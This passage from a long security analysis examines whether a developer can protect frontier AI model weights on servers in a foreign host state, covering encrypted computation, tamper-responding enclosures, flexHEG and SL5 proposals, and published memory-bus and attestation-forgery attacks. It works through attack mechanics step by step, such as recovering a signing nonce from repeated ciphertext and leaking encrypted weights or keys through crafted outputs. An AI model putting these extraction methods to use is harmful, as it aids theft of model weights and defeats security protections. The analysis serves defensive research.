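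Even a fast, perfect obfuscator would give the host state a working copy of the model. The state could run the copy as often as it liked without the developer's permission, and use the answers to train its own model. It would have trouble altering the original, for example to remove restrictions, but it would have much of what a thief wants. FHE is better in this respect, because the state can't read any answers without the developer's help.

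### What the developer still has to assume

The security of CKKS depends on the difficulty of a problem called ring learning with errors. Roughly, an attacker has to find a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. There is no proof that this is hard, but no one has published an efficient way to do it, even with a quantum computer. The systems in the table use settings for which the best known attacks should take about 2^128 steps.

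The developer also has to implement the scheme correctly. If its software at home generated predictable keys or too little noise, the state might decrypt the weights without solving the hard mathematical problem that the encryption relies on. The machines abroad, though, hold no unencrypted secret that someone could discover by measuring their power use.

A harder problem is that a host state has no reason to carry out the computation correctly. The usual security analysis assumes an honest but curious server, which tries to learn secrets but does the computation as instructed. Yu, Soto et al. and Fan et al. both make this assumption.

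Suppose the state wants a weight w between 0 and 255. Its server can use the encrypted weight to compute a fake answer in which token number k gets the score −(w − k)², for every k from 0 to 255, and all other tokens get much lower scores. Token w then has the highest score. The developer decrypts the scores, picks that token and sends it back, so the state learns the weight.

Stealing a trillion weights this way would take a trillion tokens. The decryption key is a much better target, because in these systems it may have only 65,536 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1. The server needs encrypted forms of the key for its multiplications, so the state could try the same method on them. At one coefficient per token, stealing the key would take no more tokens than a short novel contains.

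The developer could require the server to prove that it ran the right computation. Allen and colleagues describe such methods, called verifiable computing, in which checking the proof typically takes much less computation than repeating the work. Producing the proof would slow the server down even more. A simpler defense is to recompute a random 1% of the tokens at home, where the model runs unencrypted. If an attack needed thousands of fake answers, the developer would almost certainly catch it early and could stop decrypting the server's answers.

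The developer should also keep the decrypted scores private and send back only the chosen token, which reveals far less. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that the small errors in CKKS results can reveal the key to someone who sees the full decrypted numbers.

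## The view that sealed, self-erasing hardware can hold out

Computing on encrypted weights is still far too slow for a large model, so for now servers abroad have to hold unencrypted weights. Supporters of sealed hardware accept this, and they accept that anyone with enough money can defeat any physical barrier. They argue that a barrier still succeeds if it makes the weights cost more to reach than a state would pay, or delays the state until the model is obsolete.

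*Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) traces the idea of sealed, self-erasing hardware to military cipher machines and to the modules that banks use to protect customers' PINs. The designers of both expected that an adversary might get hold of a device.

### How the casing responds to an intruder

A tamper-responding enclosure is a casing that detects attempts to open it and erases the secrets inside. Its main sensor is usually a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth through every wall with gaps narrower than a drill bit. A circuit inside continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge). If a drill cuts the conductor or presses two strands together, the measurement changes and the circuit erases the keys.

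A mesh doesn't stop every attack, so enclosures add other sensors:

- Temperature sensors react to the extreme cold used in cold-boot attacks.
- Voltage sensors react to sudden dips like the ones that broke the Xbox One.
- Light sensors react when someone opens the casing or aims a laser at the chip.
- Radiation sensors react to X-rays, which can reveal the layout of the interior and can make some kinds of memory retain data that the circuit tries to erase.

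Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recommend a network of sensors that can each trigger erasure independently, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling a single circuit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a newer approach, in which a transmitter fills the casing with radio waves and a receiver detects changes in their reflections. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype of this approach, which researchers had tested only against metal probes.

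A battery keeps the sensors running when the host cuts the power, and the circuit can erase the keys before the battery runs out. The battery could also power the erasure timer that leases need, and the host couldn't pause that timer without breaking into the casing.

Erasing a 32-byte key is almost instant, but a running GPU in the example rack also holds 14 GB of decrypted weights. Overwriting them at 3 TB per second, roughly the memory speed of an H100, takes about 5 milliseconds. A drill moving at 1 millimeter per second advances only 5 thousandths of a millimeter in that time. But overwriting works only if the GPU still has power and a working memory controller, and an attacker would try to disable both.

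A GPU that encrypted its own memory would avoid this problem, because the circuit would only have to erase the key. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would use about 11% of the chip's power.

### Making a key from the casing

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can control or copy, so the device doesn't have to store the key. In an enclosure, the chip could measure the mesh's electrical properties at hundreds of points and turn each measurement into a 0 or a 1. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer calculate the key.

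The measurements also drift slightly with temperature and age, so the chip has to correct small errors. Suppose five points on a new casing give 01101, and the manufacturer wants them to represent a key bit of 1, which it writes five times as 11111. It compares the two digit by digit, writes a 1 wherever they differ, and stores the result on the chip:

01101 ⊕ 11111 = 10010

On a warm day, the chip measures 01001, with one digit wrong. Combining this with the stored number, 10010, gives 11011, which is mostly 1s, so the chip still recovers a 1. If a drill changes the measurement to 10011, the result is 00001, and the chip recovers a 0 instead. An attacker who reads the stored number doesn't learn the key bit, because a casing that measured 10010 and a key bit of 0 would produce the same stored number.

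A small hole in the mesh might not destroy enough of the key. If it destroys 20 of the 256 bits and the attacker knows which ones, he has to try only 2^20 candidates, about a million, which takes a computer seconds at most. The mesh therefore has to be fine enough that any hole big enough to be useful to an attacker destroys at least a hundred or so bits.

PUFs don't need a battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key might take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A running GPU has also already decrypted the weights, so damaging the casing doesn't remove them from memory. A PUF therefore works best for a machine that is switched off, and a running one still needs active sensors. An attacker who got inside without ruining the mesh could also use a microscopic probe or a laser to read the key as it passed through the chip's wiring.

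### What Level 4 certification shows

FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection, and Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show signs of tampering. At Level 3, a device must also erase its keys when someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, it must detect when someone penetrates its casing from any direction and immediately erase its keys. It must also resist deliberately induced faults and abnormal voltages and temperatures.

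In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of them but were unsure how the devices would fare against a state. Neither company publishes much about its defenses. As with the Xbox One, the lack of a public break is only weak evidence that the devices would withstand a state.

Someone broke an older IBM device, the 4758, without getting through its casing. Banks used the 4758, a card that fitted inside a PC and cost about $4,000, to protect their keys. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, it was the first device of its kind to earn the highest rating under an earlier version of the standard.

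Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, two Cambridge researchers, attacked the software that many banks ran on the card. The software was supposed to require two or more people to combine their permissions for sensitive operations, but the attack let one person with very limited permissions extract keys alone. Clayton and Bond explain in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* that they collected the data they needed in a single 10-minute session, then used a cheap programmable chip to find the keys by guessing. Only cards running that software were vulnerable, and no physical attack on the card was known, according to the University of Cambridge site. Arnold (2002), an IBM employee, wrote in a mailing-list reply that the company had fixed the flaw and that nobody had reported a real attack using it.

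This example supports both sides. No one is publicly known to have broken through the casing, but the attackers didn't need to, because the card had to accept commands from outside. A sealed AI rack would have to answer users all day and run far more complicated software than the card did.

### Three proposals for AI hardware

Petrie and Aarne's paper is part of a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-responding enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would control and encrypt what leaves the enclosure. The main purpose is to let countries verify that others are keeping to AI agreements, such as limits on training. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also describes a use that fits the developer's problem, in which a model could run in a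 less trusted country and people there could use it privately but couldn't extract it.

Petrie and colleagues' flexHEG design deliberately has no way to trigger the tamper response remotely, because someone could use it to sabotage the chips. During a raid, the developer therefore couldn't order the enclosures to erase themselves, but it could let the chips' authorization expire. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should stop working unless they install a firmware update regularly, such as every three months. However, the people who can sign these updates could also weaken the protection from inside. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

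A more radical proposal is to replace the GPU with a secure weight module. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation on them. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only the operations needed to run a model. The developer could write to the section of memory holding the weights only once, and there would be no path from that section to the output. The module would address the weakness that Clayton and Bond exploited, because an attacker would have much less software to manipulate. It would also reduce the danger that a bug in approved software lets the host copy the example model in 16 seconds.

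Experts consulted for Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 agenda ranked the module eighth in importance among AI security priorities. But it scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a public library of security materials. The formula divides a project's importance by the effort required and by the number of groups working on it, including the new project. The low score therefore means the module would be hard to build relative to its benefit. Existing sealed modules contain fairly simple chips, and nobody has put the equivalent of a full GPU in one. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production.

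They also note that FIPS 140-3 was not written explicitly with states in mind, so even a Level 4 module would need a stricter specification. Leading firms estimated that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that includes staff from AI developers, is trying to write such requirements. In March 2026 it published a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public research. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne proposed spending $10 million to $100 million to develop a working flexHEG.

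Thiergart and colleagues found that today's AI chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, memory isolation depends on a trusted execution environment in the CPU, and the makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. The draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including in the cores that do the arithmetic. It lets each organization choose the mechanism, and it leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time. The SL5 Task Force says on its website that current best practices do not reach SL5.

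A campus abroad would have trouble meeting the draft's other requirements. Only specially vetted staff could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. The building would have to block radio emissions and filter its power supply. A host state can ignore the entry rules and remove the filters, so a sealed rack abroad would need its shielding inside the casing. The draft also forbids connections to outside networks, which rules out serving the public.

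One of its requirements would work well inside a sealed rack, however. The draft calls for a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. If the example rack produces 10,000 tokens per second at four bytes each, it needs to send out only 40 KB per second:

10^12 bytes ÷ 40,000 bytes/s = 25,000,000 s ≈ 290 days

At that limit, a host that exploited a software bug to copy the model would need more than nine months instead of seconds, and users would get no answers during that time. The limit has to be inside the enclosure, because otherwise the host could bypass it.

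### Heat, cables and repairs

AI chips are much harder to seal than the cards that banks use because they give off far more heat. The IBM 4758, one of those cards, was a PCI card, and PCI cards can draw at most 25 watts. NVIDIA's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 gives off up to about 86 kilowatts. Removing that heat takes about two liters of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C as it passes through the rack, and the pipes have to go through the wall of the sealed enclosure.

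Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to cool chips inside a sealed enclosure. The enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Air could flow through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. Water could circulate in a closed loop inside the casing and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The closed loop seems the safest, because no opening would lead directly to the chips.

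Data also has to pass through the enclosure. If each GPU has its own enclosure, the fast links to other GPUs cross it, carrying 900 GB per second for an H100. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Enclosing the whole rack would avoid the need for this encryption because the links would stay inside.

But a larger enclosure contains more parts that can fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about 14 interruptions a year. A restart would fix some of them, but if even a quarter required repairs inside the enclosure, a technician would have to open it three or four times a year. Each repair would give the host an opportunity to fit a tap. The developer could instead include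 spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place, but this would raise the price of each rack.

False alarms are a problem for enclosures of any size. Suppose each enclosure has one false alarm every 100 years. A campus with 500,000 GPUs in separate enclosures would have 5,000 a year, or about 14 a day. The developer could send the key again after each one, but it couldn't tell from abroad whether a sensor had failed or someone had drilled into the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should regularly report that it is intact, so that someone can investigate when the reports stop. In a foreign country, the investigators would need the host's permission to enter. A host secretly practicing an attack could ruin a few GPUs each week and blame faulty sensors.

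Replacing existing chips would also take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all the leading designs, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years matters for a treaty, which fails if countries can keep using unsealed chips. A developer protecting its own weights needs sealed hardware only on its foreign campus, so the estimate of one to four years is more relevant. Adding enclosures to finished machines could be faster, but the enclosures would be easier to separate from the chips.

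### How many chances the state gets

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat. They still judge that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise" them. They could not estimate how much each additional device would cost a state once it had worked out a method.

This is a serious concession from people who want to build these enclosures, although it matters less for enforcing limits on a country's chips than for protecting data. A country trying to escape those limits might have to open thousands or millions of enclosures but, as Petrie and Aarne point out, someone stealing data might need to open only one.

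A developer can make that number larger by sealing each GPU separately. Suppose an attack on an enclosure succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise erases the contents. The state has seized 100 racks running the same model and kept them powered. If each rack has a single enclosure, the state has a good chance of getting the whole model:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each GPU has its own enclosure, the state has the same 63% chance of getting any one slice, but it needs all 72. Its chance of getting the whole model is 0.63^72, which is practically zero. Small enclosures are therefore much safer against an attack that rarely works, provided no single GPU holds a key to the other slices.

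This advantage disappears as the state gets better at the attack. If the attack works 10% of the time, the chance of getting all 72 slices from the same 100 racks is over 99%. The state could practice on similar enclosures beforehand if it could get them. Unlike ordinary GPUs, which approved buyers in the UAE can import without a license, sealed modules might never go on sale. The developer could keep ownership of every module and count them, but the state could still divert some in transit or report them as broken.

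A sealed enclosure would at least make the cheaper attacks on servers much harder, because the state would have to get through its mesh before attaching anything to a memory bus. In the terms used for the ten routes, memory taps are "closable with major drawbacks" against a state that can't defeat the enclosure. Nobody has publicly shown that an enclosure can keep out a state willing to open the chips.

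### Locks on nuclear weapons

The locks on American nuclear weapons in allied countries are the closest precedent for hardware that has to resist the country holding it. Little is publicly known about how the locks work or how long they would hold, so they tell us more about what a government was willing to rely on than about what sealed hardware can withstand. The United States also never relied on locks alone. Anderson and Kuhn describe the guards and inspections it used alongside them.

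In some ways, weights are easier to protect than a bomb. A mechanism that wrecks a bomb by mistake destroys an expensive weapon, so its designers have to be cautious about what sets it off. If an enclosure erases weights by mistake, the developer still has another copy at home and loses only some service, so it can make the sensors much more sensitive. A thief can also salvage the nuclear material from a wrecked bomb but can recover nothing from properly erased weights.

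But a bomb can stay locked for its entire life, with its unlock code kept elsewhere until someone decides to use the bomb, much like an encrypted disk whose key is abroad. A server rack has to keep the model weights decrypted while it serves users, which leaves the enclosure as the only barrier.

A renegade government that sacrificed several bombs to get one that worked would have one bomb, and the United States would know that it was missing. But a state that sacrificed a hundred racks to get one copy of the weights could make as many copies as it liked. If the state worked slowly enough, the developer might see only a series of hardware failures.

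## How deep into the hardware a state must go, and what it costs

No one yet sells an AI GPU in a self-erasing casing, so a host state today faces ordinary server chips. Experts disagree about how far into those chips it has to get. Supporters of attested hardware say that a thief finds only encrypted data outside the chips, so the state would have to open GPUs one by one. Supporters of the possession argument expect the state to find an easier way. Since late 2024, researchers have published several attacks that support this prediction by defeating attestation with cheap equipment and without opening any chips.

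### Tampering with the memory bus

The CPU encrypts a protected program's data before sending it to the memory modules, but it relies on the modules to store the data at the right address.

BadRAM, an attack that European researchers disclosed in December 2024, makes a memory module report a false size to the CPU when the server starts. Suppose a module has 8 cells, numbered 0 to 7, but reports 16. Address 13 then leads to the same cell as address 5. If address 5 belongs to a protected virtual machine, the CPU stops the host from using it, but the host can reach the same cell through address 13. The data there is encrypted, but the host can save it and put it back later. Intel's old counter tree would have detected this replay. The researchers modified a virtual machine and used the attack to make AMD servers attest that it was unmodified. Their equipment cost about $10. AMD responded with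 firmware that checks the modules at startup.

Battering RAM, an attack published in 2025, gets around such checks. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a roughly $50 interposer that behaves normally at startup and turns on the false addressing later. According to Intel, it gives an attacker arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX is supposed to protect.

WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed on September 30, 2025, only records traffic. The researchers used under $1,000 of equipment and took under 45 minutes to get a signing key that let them forge SGX attestation reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

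WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* points out. A developer could have avoided both by using newer servers. Four weeks after WireTap, the same group disclosed TEE.fail, which works on the DDR5 memory in current servers.

### How repeated ciphertext reveals a signing key

On Intel and AMD server processors, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. TEE.fail uses this to attack a program that creates digital signatures.

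To make a signature, the program picks a new secret number k. It then publishes two numbers, r and s, that satisfy this equation, where h is the fingerprint of the message, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number:

s · k = h + r · d (mod n)

Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for the private key, d. Suppose n is 101, h is 10, r is 7, s is 27 and k is 69. Then 27 × 69 = 1,863, which is 45 modulo 101, so d is (45 − 10) ÷ 7 = 5.

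The observer can find k by watching the memory bus. Suppose the program processes k in base 4, where 69 has the digits 1, 0, 1, 1. For each digit, it writes a corresponding value to the same block of memory. The CPU encrypts these values, and the observer sees:

C1, 9F, C1, C1

He can tell that the first, third and fourth digits are the same and the second is different. The repeated digit has four possible values and the other has three, so only 12 numbers fit. He works out a private key from each one and keeps the key that matches the public key in the chip's certificate.

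If the encryption included a counter that changed with every write, the attacker would see four unrelated values and would have to consider all 4^4 = 256 combinations. For a real 256-bit number, he would have to consider 2^256 possibilities.

The real attack works on the same principle, but with more possible values per step. In TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a dictionary of the encrypted values and used it to read the secret number from a single signing operation.

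The attackers also had to control the server's operating system, to keep the program's relevant data on the memory module they were watching and to pause the program at the right moments. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that lists this control as a requirement of the attack. The requirement wouldn't hinder a host state, which already controls the operating system.

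### What TEE.fail obtained

Earlier work estimated that the equipment for this kind of tap cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built one for under $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces, and they say computer hobbyists could do the same. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in the report Schneier quotes, to about 15, according to the Ritual engineer, which is short enough to fit into an ordinary repair.

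They extracted an attestation key from a fully patched Intel machine and could then sign reports for any software on any computer, including one with no TEE. The Ritual engineer notes that one forged report passed verification at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

Chuang and colleagues got past NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. They took a genuine GPU report from another computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a chat interface for a language model, which passed attestation even though it had no TEE protection.

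AMD's newest server processors had a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from reading it with a tap on the wires. The researchers used such a tap to extract signing keys from a program inside a protected AMD virtual machine, even though its programmers had written it to resist side-channel attacks.

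This last result differs from the one on Intel because the keys belonged to the program rather than the chip. Intel chips keep their attestation key in main memory while using it, whereas AMD chips handle theirs in a separate security processor. But a state tapping an AMD server could still target the temporary private key that a virtual machine uses to receive the key to the weights.

Intel told the researchers that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. AMD doesn't plan any mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

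These attacks tap the CPU's memory, but the weights are in GPU memory, so the state has to get them indirectly. If the developer's key server accepts any genuine Intel chip, the state can buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key and use it to send a forged report. The key server will reply with the data key, and the state can then decrypt the stored weights without going near the rack.

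The developer's log would show an ordinary key release. Forgery is mainly useful to a covert host, because the developer would stop releasing keys after an open seizure.

### New attacks in 2026

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software, so a tap isn't always necessary.

AMD designed these chips so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't compromise newer versions. The chip derives its signing key by hashing a root secret many times, with fewer hashes for newer firmware. In simplified form, version 10 gets the result of 245 hashes and version 11 the result of 244. Someone who breaks version 11 can hash its value once more to get version 10's, but someone who breaks version 10 can't get version 11's, because nobody can reverse the hash. However, an attacker who gets the root secret can calculate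 the key for every version.

Shen and Qin exploited a flaw in how the security processor's built-in startup code decrypts firmware. AMD had acknowledged the flaw in 2021. It let them run their own firmware and reach the fuses, tiny elements in the chip that permanently store the root secret. AMD had protected the fuses from reading but not properly from writing, so Shen and Qin could recover the secret in two ways. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including the latest.

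They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this design, so a developer can protect itself by refusing to send keys to Milan servers. But the attack shows that control of the host's software (route 3) can lead to forged attestation (route 5) without physical access. Before May 2026, a developer that approved fully updated Milan machines would have had no reason to think its policy was unsafe.

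The new attacks on NVIDIA hardware are less relevant. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two that repeatedly access parts of a graphics card's memory until bits flip in neighboring parts. They can give the attacker full control of the host computer, which a state holding the servers already has. The named targets are workstation and consumer cards, not the GPUs that serve the largest models.

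No one appears to have published a physical attack that extracts weights or a signing key from a Blackwell or Rubin data-center GPU. The 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack use NVIDIA's own Arm-based design, which none of the bus attacks targeted. These chips are new, though, and researchers outside NVIDIA have had little time to study them.

Blackwell systems can also depend on older parts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as always protected on the CPU, the GPU and the links between them. But in its setup, the developer verifies this with both an Intel report and an NVIDIA report, and TEE.fail can forge the Intel report.

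### Lists of known chips and buildings

Every server CPU has a permanent identifier, which the manufacturer's certificate ties to the chip's attestation key. The developer can record the identifiers of the 36 CPUs in its rack and have its key server reject reports from all other chips, which makes a key stolen from a second-hand server useless.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version of this in which the organization that runs the machines signs a certificate for each chip. Checking the certificate adds about 5 milliseconds to verification. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, and Sakurai reports that it now ships with Intel's attestation software.

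The list makes the state's job harder, because it has to tap one of 36 known CPUs instead of any server it can buy, and the developer can watch those 36 for unexplained restarts. But the state holds all 36 and needs only one key to produce reports that pass the check. Sakurai's design assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the organization's machines and leaves the organization to secure them.

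Proof of location has the same limitation. In the Proof of Cloud project, witnesses confirm that particular chips are in a particular provider's data center. This defeats an attacker who runs a server at home and pretends it belongs to a large cloud company, but not a government that controls the data center, because the chips really would be there.

A reader of the Ritual engineer's post similarly objected that the post first describes governments compelling cloud companies and then recommends relying on those companies. The engineer replied that endorsements from cloud companies deal with the physical attacks, but conceded that the threat from governments remains.

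*Attestable Audit* (2026) draws a more general lesson from TEE.fail, recommending that no party with an incentive to cheat have physical access to the machine and that a neutral third party host it. A neutral host for the developer's campus would have to be outside the country, which defeats the purpose of building in the country.

### Binding the CPU to the GPU

Another defense is for the GPU to include in its signed report a number that identifies its current connection to the CPU. An attacker then couldn't use a report from another computer, because the number wouldn't match. NVIDIA is working on this for whole racks. A talk on NVIDIA's attestation at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) listed, among the challenges the company had encountered, binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution.

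This would stop the trick that Chuang and colleagues used, but a state that can forge CPU reports can instead connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected computer and forge a report that the computer is a TEE. The GPU then correctly reports that it is connected to this computer. If the developer sends the key to the CPU, the state can read it.

Binding is more useful if the developer sends the key directly to the GPU, one of two arrangements that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. A forged CPU report would then not expose the key, so the state would have to get it from the GPU or forge the GPU's own report. NVIDIA says it fuses the signing key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture and never exposes it to software or the host. The published bus taps don't reach that key. If a developer could make this arrangement work, the state would have to attack the GPU itself, which is what supporters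 of attested hardware say their approach achieves.

### Randomized encryption

The most direct fix for TEE.fail is encryption that produces different bytes each time it encrypts the same data, as it did on Intel's earlier chips, but the size of modern memory makes this difficult. Chuang and colleagues call for more research on doing it at scale. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

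Software can imitate it for small amounts of data. A news report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's 2025 post describes adding a changing 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption. Together they fill one 128-bit block, so the data takes up twice as much memory. A terabyte of data would need an extra terabyte of memory, but the programs that handle keys need only a few kilobytes.

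The developer can add a counter to protect its own keys, but not Intel's attestation key, because Intel writes the program that uses that key. A counter also works only against an attacker who observes data without changing it. An attacker who can put old data back, as in Battering RAM, could restore an old counter too.

### Inside the GPU package

If the developer prevented forgery, the state would have to get the weights from the GPUs. On a GPU without a confidential mode, it could still do this from outside. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, which recovered neural networks without any loss just by recording the traffic between CPU and GPU. A confidential GPU encrypts that traffic, so the state would next target the GPU's memory.

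Jain and colleagues say that NVIDIA's confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell controls access to the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. They conclude that someone who probed the hardware could read the weights directly, though they don't demonstrate the attack. It would be much harder than tapping a memory module, because the memory chips are stacked next to the processor inside the same package, and the wires between them are far thinner than a hair.

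A rough calculation gives an idea of the work. If the example rack uses Blackwell GPUs, each GPU has eight memory stacks with 1,024 data wires per stack:

8 × 1,024 = 8,192 wires

Recording one GPU would take 341 days if the state could record only one wire at a time and needed an hour for each, or less than four days if it could record 100 wires at once. Nobody has published an attempt, so it is unclear which estimate is closer, or whether the GPU would keep working after someone opened its package. The state would benefit from the fact that the weights never change. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker can observe the same data repeatedly and combine partial recordings.

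The paper's own defense scatters the weights around GPU memory in a secret order. This slows the GPU very little, and someone who copied the raw memory would get a jumble of fragments. But the defense is meant to raise the attacker's costs, not to keep the weights secret. It also isn't designed to stop attackers who control the server's operating system or hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines), and a state that holds the servers controls both.

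Fault injection, the technique that broke the Xbox One, affects the inside of a chip without opening it. Shen and Qin cite earlier work that used it to load malicious firmware onto AMD's security processor. If it also worked on a GPU during startup, the GPU might run the state's firmware while reporting an approved version, and would then receive the key. This would be far cheaper than probing thousands of wires, but there seems to be no public test of whether current data-center GPUs resist it.

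### Reading weights from power and emissions

A chip's power use and radio emissions can reveal weights as well as keys. Batina and colleagues showed this in 2019 for neural networks small enough to run on a microcontroller, the kind of chip found in household appliances. Horvath and colleagues later recovered weights of image-recognition networks from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras. Networks of that kind typically have a few million weights, while the example model has a trillion, more than 100,000 times as many.

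Data-center GPUs are harder to measure because they perform many operations at once. If a GPU performs 250,000 multiplications at the same instant and they vary independently, the combined noise from the others is about √250,000 = 500 times as strong as the signal from one. Averaging n measurements reduces noise by a factor of √n, so the attacker needs about 500² = 250,000 measurements to make the noise as small as the signal.

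That number isn't prohibitive, since a rack can produce thousands of tokens per second. The attacker's bigger difficulty is knowing which numbers the GPU is multiplying by the weights. He knows them for the first layer if he writes the prompts himself. For each later layer, he has to calculate them from the weights he has already recovered, so small errors accumulate through the model. No published attack has come close to recovering a large language model this way.

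A key is a much better target than the weights, because it is 32 bytes long instead of a terabyte. An attacker who can measure a GPU's emissions well enough to recover any weights should probably focus on the moment when the GPU decrypts them, to recover the key.

### The cost per chip

Attacks that yield a key and attacks that open chips have very different economics. Forging attestation is a class break, meaning that once the state has the method, it can attack every machine of the same kind. The state also needs to succeed only once, so $1,000 of equipment and a single server might be enough to get the whole model.

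Opening chips has to succeed for every slice. With the $1 billion that the draft SL5 standard assumes for the strongest attackers, the state could spend:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ 72 ≈ $14 million per slice

If half its attempts fail, the state has to open two GPUs per slice on average, which leaves about $7 million per GPU. If it also spends half the budget on developing the method, about $3.5 million per GPU is left. A focused ion beam workstation cost several million dollars in 1996, so even that could pay for serious laboratory work on every chip.

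Running the model on fewer GPUs would help the state. If the developer used 16 GPUs instead of 72, the budget would be about $62 million per slice. Splitting the model across more GPUs therefore makes physical extraction more expensive, although it does nothing to prevent forgery.

These averages also assume that the state has spare copies of each slice, which a large campus would provide. Even with ten racks running the same model, a state using a method that works half the time would have about a 93% chance of getting every slice.

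At this scale, the cost of the tenth successful extraction relative to the first matters far more than the price of a GPU. The 72 slices are a real obstacle if specialists have to repeat slow, delicate work each time, but if engineers can make the method routine, opening chips starts to resemble a class break as well.

### The weakest copy

All of these calculations concern the machines that the developer protects best. Every copy of the model contains the same weights, so the state will attack whichever copy is easiest to get. Suppose the developer uses 30 sites, each with an independent 2% chance of losing the weights. The chance that at least one of them does is:

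1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45%

Giving each site its own data key doesn't change this, because each key decrypts a copy of the same model. One old server type on the approved list could undo the protection at every other site.

All the computers that validated transactions on the blockchain network Secret shared one master key, which each kept inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues tapped the memory of one computer, extracted its private key and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge a report. The Ritual engineer explains that adding operators makes wrong results easier to detect, because one honest operator can notice a discrepancy, but also makes a secret harder to keep, because each operator that holds it is another point of failure.

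### A test that could settle the point

A developer could find out how deep into the hardware a state would have to go by paying a well-equipped laboratory to attack a running rack in confidential mode. The developer would also supply identical machines to practice on. The rack's GPUs would hold random numbers instead of weights, so that nothing valuable was at risk and the laboratory couldn't guess any parts it failed to extract.

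The laboratory would have two tasks. In the first, it would try to get the data key from a key server that accepts only the chips in that rack. Given the published attacks, Intel and AMD servers without additional protection would probably fail to protect the key. The result would be more informative for a system that sends the key only to the GPU. In the second task, the key server would be offline, and the laboratory would try to read the random numbers from GPU memory.

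The developer should record how much money and time it took to extract the first slice and the tenth, and how many GPUs the team ruined. Petrie and Aarne couldn't estimate this marginal cost for sealed enclosures, and there seems to be no public figure for ordinary GPUs either. If the tenth slice cost $100,000, splitting the model across 72 GPUs would offer little protection from a state. If it still cost $50 million, 72 slices would cost $3.6 billion, well over the budget in the draft standard.

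A successful test attack would put an upper limit on what a state has to spend. A failed one would be harder to interpret, because a state may know techniques that the laboratory doesn't. Failure would be stronger evidence of security if the team had hundreds of millions of dollars and several years, but a test on that scale could take longer than the model stays valuable.

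## Whether the state can get keys and signatures from the people who hold them

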